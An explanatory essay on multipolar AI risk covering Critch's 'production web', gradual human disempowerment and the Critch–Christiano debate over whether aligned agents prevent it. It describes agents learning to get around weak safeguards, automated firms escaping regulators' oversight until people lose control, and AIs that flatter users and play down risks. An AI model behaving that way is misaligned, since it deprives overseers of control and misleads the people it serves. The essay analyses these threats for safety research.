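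One of Chassang's practical suggestions needs only the first of these. Low doses of an antibiotic can breed resistant bacteria, which then pass their resistance genes to others. Agents exposed to weak safeguards may similarly learn how to get around them, and can pass on what they learn in files, prompts and code. Chassang recommends that when a laboratory finds a misbehaving agent, it also trace everything the agent wrote or opened and block other agents' access to that material.

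## The production web: automated firms that stop serving people

People's only role in Chassang's farming economy is to receive beer. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch imagines a *production web*, an economy where people own the companies, run the governments and buy the products, but still lose control.

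### How the companies leave people behind

In the story, several software firms sell a management assistant that studies a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. The assistant proves able to do most of a manager's job, including settling disputes among staff. Companies that use it outperform their competitors, who then adopt it too. Over time it replaces managers at various levels, sometimes including the chief executive.

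Highly automated companies close deals faster, and they increasingly deal with one another. Some supply materials, some run construction or utilities, and others use robots to build almost anything. Together they can operate without buying anything from the rest of the economy. Robots and software replace nearly all the remaining workers, who leave with generous payments. The companies also stop using human-run banks, which are too slow, and switch to digital currencies. Regulators then lose the records they need to track the companies.

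People live well at this stage because goods are plentiful and cheap. Low prices also protect the companies in court, since competition cases depend mainly on whether consumers have been harmed. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals threaten human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut down the well-defended plants. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, until nobody can survive.

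Each company in this story roughly tries to maximise production in its industry, because its software was trained with rewards for productive business practices. None of them sets out to harm anyone. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses the term *diffusion of responsibility* for large-scale harm of this kind, for which no one is uniquely accountable. A court or regulator would have no obvious offender to pursue.

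### A process that outlasts any participant

Critch retells the story several times with different details, but every version ends in human extinction. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and regulators demand detailed reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and stricter countries fall behind until they do the same. A faster version, with automated bargaining programs, passes the point of no return in roughly two years.

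Critch calls such a pattern a *robust agent-agnostic process*. It is robust because it gets back on course after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because different participants can carry out the same steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front may also change several times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, says that roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome better than any particular firm's behaviour does.

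A lower multiplier in either program would have ended the two booksellers' price spiral, so it was not such a process. But if one company left the production web, a competitor would take over its customers and suppliers. Critch's other main example is a pair of countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if attacked. A false alarm can start the war whether a machine or a person gives the order to retaliate, so putting people in charge of that decision may not prevent it, and reducing the reliance on threats would do more.

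A rule that slows every company may therefore meet less resistance than a request that one company slow down alone, just as it can be easier to persuade the whole group to skip the restaurant than to persuade one hungry person to stay behind.

### Why automation speeds up more automation

The production web is a network whose main nodes are companies. The other nodes are banks, governments and people, and the edges are trades, loans, dividends, taxes and regulations. The network changes as companies automate or lose business to those that do, and as they switch trading partners.

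A small invented example shows how these parts work together. Suppose a deal between two automated companies earns each of them 2. Any other deal earns each side 1, because a person has to approve it and that takes time. Automation also costs a company 0.4 per deal in mistakes that a manager would have caught. If companies meet at random and a share *a* of them have automated, an automated company earns on average

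2a + (1 − a) − 0.4 = 0.6 + a

per deal, while a company run by people earns 1. Automation therefore pays only if more than 40% of companies have already automated. Below this tipping point, automated companies do worse and go back to human managers. Above it, each company that automates gives the rest more reason to follow.

The tipping point practically disappears if companies can choose their partners, because automated companies then deal with one another and earn 1.6 even when they are a minority. On the changing networks described earlier, partner choice often helped cooperators by letting them leave defectors, but here it lets automated companies leave companies that still have people in charge.

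A law requiring a person to approve every deal would reduce an automated company's earnings to 0.6 and make automation unprofitable. But it would have to cover every company, or automated ones would move to wherever it didn't apply.

In an ordinary economy, companies that stop serving people lose customers, which creates a balancing loop. This loop weakens as companies sell more to each other. Owners and consumers gain at first, but eventually everybody loses, including the owners of the winning companies. This is collective misalignment in the sense that the agents produce an outcome their principals do not want.

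### Why institutions have needed people

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) proposes a broader scenario that involves whole economies, states and cultures. It argues that these have served people's interests partly because they could not function without people. Companies need workers, and states need the taxes those workers pay. Cultures that left their members unable to work or survive tended to die out. If AI can do the work more cheaply, these institutions can prosper without looking after people.

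Losses in one area also lead to losses in the others, and these reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion. A government that depends on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI may also give governments more influence over what people read and believe, which would make it harder for people to organise against any of this.

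Unlike the production web, gradual disempowerment need not end in extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines *permanent* disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence with no realistic way to get it back. This could happen even if people remained numerous and rich, so economic growth would be a poor warning sign. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a "Hollow Economy" in which measured activity grows explosively while people gradually lose control. It recommends shared systems for checking AI's work and liability rules that make companies pay for the risks they create.

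The process could also start before any company runs itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will first have to compete with teams that combine people and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are faster, while their work drifts away from what people value, important work could become misaligned even with a person in every team.

#### People would still own things

The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that human wages may disappear but argues that capital would still have owners. If AI systems can't own property, all income goes to people. If they can earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left. On this view, the likely result is an extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people. That would be terrible for most of humanity, but it differs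 from everyone losing control.

The objection is strong against the purely economic part of the argument. It is weaker where owners can't tell what their companies are doing, as in the production web, because shares are worth little if nobody can make the company pay out.

The law could also affect who ends up in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a kind of corporation that AI systems would run. Its response to the objection that this would hasten disempowerment is that voters could keep such corporations out of critical sectors, tie their permitted size to their record of trustworthiness, or require varied training so that they don't all have the same goals. These limits are sensible, but they depend on governments that still answer to voters, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that accountability to weaken.

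### Which premises have evidence

Both scenarios combine familiar mechanisms with predictions about how far they will go.

| Premise | Evidence | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Companies adopt automation that raises profits | Many German petrol stations adopted pricing programs, and margins rose where all local competitors had them | Companies will automate top management too, and those that refuse will fail |
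| Selection can spread behaviour that nobody chose | In Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated market, answers became less accurate when agents paid for each token | Selection among real companies will be strong enough to override their owners |
| States neglect citizens whose work they don't need | Some states that live on oil revenue answer poorly to their citizens | Established democracies will go the same way |
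| Automated companies can supply all of one another's needs | None so far | All of it |
| People will be unable to reverse the process | Only analogies, such as countries that relax rules to attract business | All of it |

The evidence on states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions may survive if they are strong when the new income arrives. The scenarios also assume that companies quickly adopt whatever is most efficient, but large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers and staff may resist.

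In a related criticism, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, contain feedback that worsens people's loss of power but none that slows it, such as protest, political organisation or open conflict. People also act on what they expect, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Widespread fear of AI could therefore set off a backlash long before people had lost much power.

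Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance will weaken, because those who resist will fall behind and people will find it harder to coordinate. But they don't estimate how much it will weaken, and resistance could plausibly stop the process in some countries and not in others.

In the 2021 discussion that followed the post, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would give up control of their technology step by step until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3% at most. These are personal judgements, since nobody has a model that could produce such figures reliably.

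### Would aligned agents let this happen?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied to Critch that the companies in the story are misaligned in the ordinary sense. He argued that companies with aligned software would also automate, trade and invest, but the proceeds would go to their shareholders. An aligned AI chief executive would explain the danger to the board, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as to build the next factory. Christiano therefore asked at which point in the story an aligned system would make the fatal decision.

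Critch answered that the board makes it. At first, the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to hold fewer. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead because competitors have done the same. The software follows its instructions throughout. The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each cuts its meetings to keep up with the others even though every board would prefer that all of them kept the meetings.

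Christiano was not persuaded, arguing that a system that keeps its owner content while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a central example of misalignment, and that a system that needs constant checking to prevent this drift was never aligned. Critch thinks of alignment as a matter of degree, in which small faults add up. For instance, if an agent makes the right decision 99.99% of the time, the chance that it gets all of 10,000 decisions right is only 37%.

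The disagreement is partly about the word "aligned". Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, objects to inferring misalignment from bad outcomes. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It might have been aligned by any standard available at the time, even if transformers later caused great harm. If every system that contributes to a disaster counts as misaligned, then by definition aligned systems never cause one. A fairer test would be whether the chief executive did what the board wanted, given what both knew. In Critch's version, the chief executive passes this test when it cuts the meetings, but it is much less clear that it passes when it uses up the last farmland.

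Kulveit and colleagues give another reason to doubt that alignment with a principal is enough. Most AI systems will work for companies and governments, which may serve people less well than they seem to. An agent could be perfectly aligned with such an organisation and still help it push people aside.

#### How much does it cost to keep people in charge?

Christiano also argued that companies which look after people would lose ground very slowly. If one investor saves 95% of their income and everyone else saves 99%, then by Christiano's rough estimate the investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold.

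The effect is even smaller if wealth grows in proportion to the share saved. If a company grows more slowly than its rivals by a fraction h, then by the time they have grown by a factor of G, its size relative to theirs has changed by a factor of

G^(−h)

Christiano's investor has an h of about 4%.

| Growth penalty (h) | Relative size after rivals grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 1% | 91% |
| 4% | 69% |
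| 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 1% |

The size of the penalty matters a great deal. Feeding and housing people would take a tiny part of an economy 10,000 times as large as today's, and Critch agrees that the long-run cost is small. Critch is concerned about the period when companies are changing fastest. A board that needs a week to approve what a rival's software decides in an hour could face a penalty near the bottom of the table, though nobody has measured it.

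Critch also suggested that the parts of rival societies devoted to production might cooperate better than the societies themselves do, because production is easier to bargain over than human values. Christiano asked for an example and offered a counterexample: an American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money, so selection would work against it. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both benefited. That example shows that companies can make mutually beneficial deals, but not that they would cooperate against their owners. Critch's case is stronger without this claim, because competition alone is enough to make the boards give up their meetings.

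#### What the experiments can settle

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose": a guarantee about each agent doesn't carry over to the group. As evidence, Großmann cites the experiments on conformity, on teams that behave less ethically than single agents, and on the order in which agents speak, but acknowledges that none of them shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The experiments are good evidence about today's safety training but provide little evidence about the agents Christiano has in mind.

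The theoretical results are more relevant. Sourbut and colleagues proved that perfectly aligned and capable agents can leave their principals with almost the worst possible outcome. But their agents had no way to make a binding agreement, and Christiano expects aligned agents to help people make such agreements. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, added that aligned systems could design the tools for cooperation themselves.

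Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, avoid the question of perfect alignment by assuming a mixed population of agents. In their example, a hundred fishing crews hear a warning that there are whales ahead. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep going and come home with a full catch. Next time, fewer crews are likely to turn back. Crews at least have fines and reputations to worry about, while AI agents so far have little of either. The example is a good argument for rules that cover every agent, but it does not show that aligned agents cause harm, because the trouble starts with the ten crews that ignored the warning. Bariach and Law also consider it essential to keep working on aligning individual models.

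That work would still be necessary even if agents cooperated better. As *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* points out, agents can learn to trust each other through records of their actions, deposits they lose if they cheat, or proof of which program they are running. But a developer can't learn from any of these what goals a new, more capable model will end up with. An obedient system might even build such a model on request, whatever the new model's goals. This is a reason to think alignment will remain difficult, but it doesn't show that solving alignment would be enough to prevent a production web.

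### What each side has to assume

| | Individual alignment is not enough | Individual alignment is the hard part |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Keeping people in charge slows companies so much that rivals soon overtake them | The penalty is small, or works slowly enough for people to respond |
| Foresight | Agents don't foresee the combined effect, or people ignore their warnings | Agents foresee it and say so, and people listen |
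| Binding agreements | Companies and states can't agree to slow down, or can't enforce an agreement | A few powerful parties can agree, with help from their agents |

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives the best case for optimism that people would foresee a loss of control. The leaders of the main governments and AI companies could ask a truthful and extremely capable adviser whether they were about to lose control, and they would have strong reason to act on the answer. The essay's guess is that all of humanity losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

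It also argues that a half-aligned world may not last. AI systems that are aligned well enough to help with alignment research would improve their successors, which would help even more. Systems that fall short would make little progress and might become openly dangerous. If these are the only two stable states, the world would not stay between them long enough for a slow loss of control.

But the same essay describes how the optimistic case could fail. In this scenario, about 20 leading companies compete for customers, and many people prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. They come to believe that whatever their AI systems do with the world's resources is fine, because that belief justifies how they already live. A truthful AI adviser can't help people who have chosen one that flatters them instead. Whether the flattering AI is "aligned" with its user depends on whether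 alignment means giving people what they ask for now or what they would want on reflection.

Whether firms can make reliable agreements is probably the most important point of disagreement, because a reliable agreement would remove the competitive pressure. Suppose two boards promise to keep their meetings, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each gives up its meetings for good once it discovers that the other has broken the promise. The promise can hold only if the chance of discovery in each round is at least (1 − δ)/δ, the same threshold as for the chance that a neighbour leaves a defector on a changing network. At δ = 0.9, the threshold is only 11%. If a temporary lead could put a rival out of business, δ might be 0.6, and the boards would need to discover a violation 67% of the time. If δ is below 0.5, even perfect monitoring isn't enough. Critch's pessimism and Christiano's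 optimism could therefore both be right, under different conditions.

A few governments could monitor each other more easily than thousands of companies could. Companies might not be allowed to agree to slow down, because such an agreement among competitors can look like a cartel. Governments would probably have to make the agreement themselves or permit companies to make one. They would also need to act while boards still met regularly with their automated chief executives, because a board that no longer knew what its company was doing could not promise anything on its behalf.
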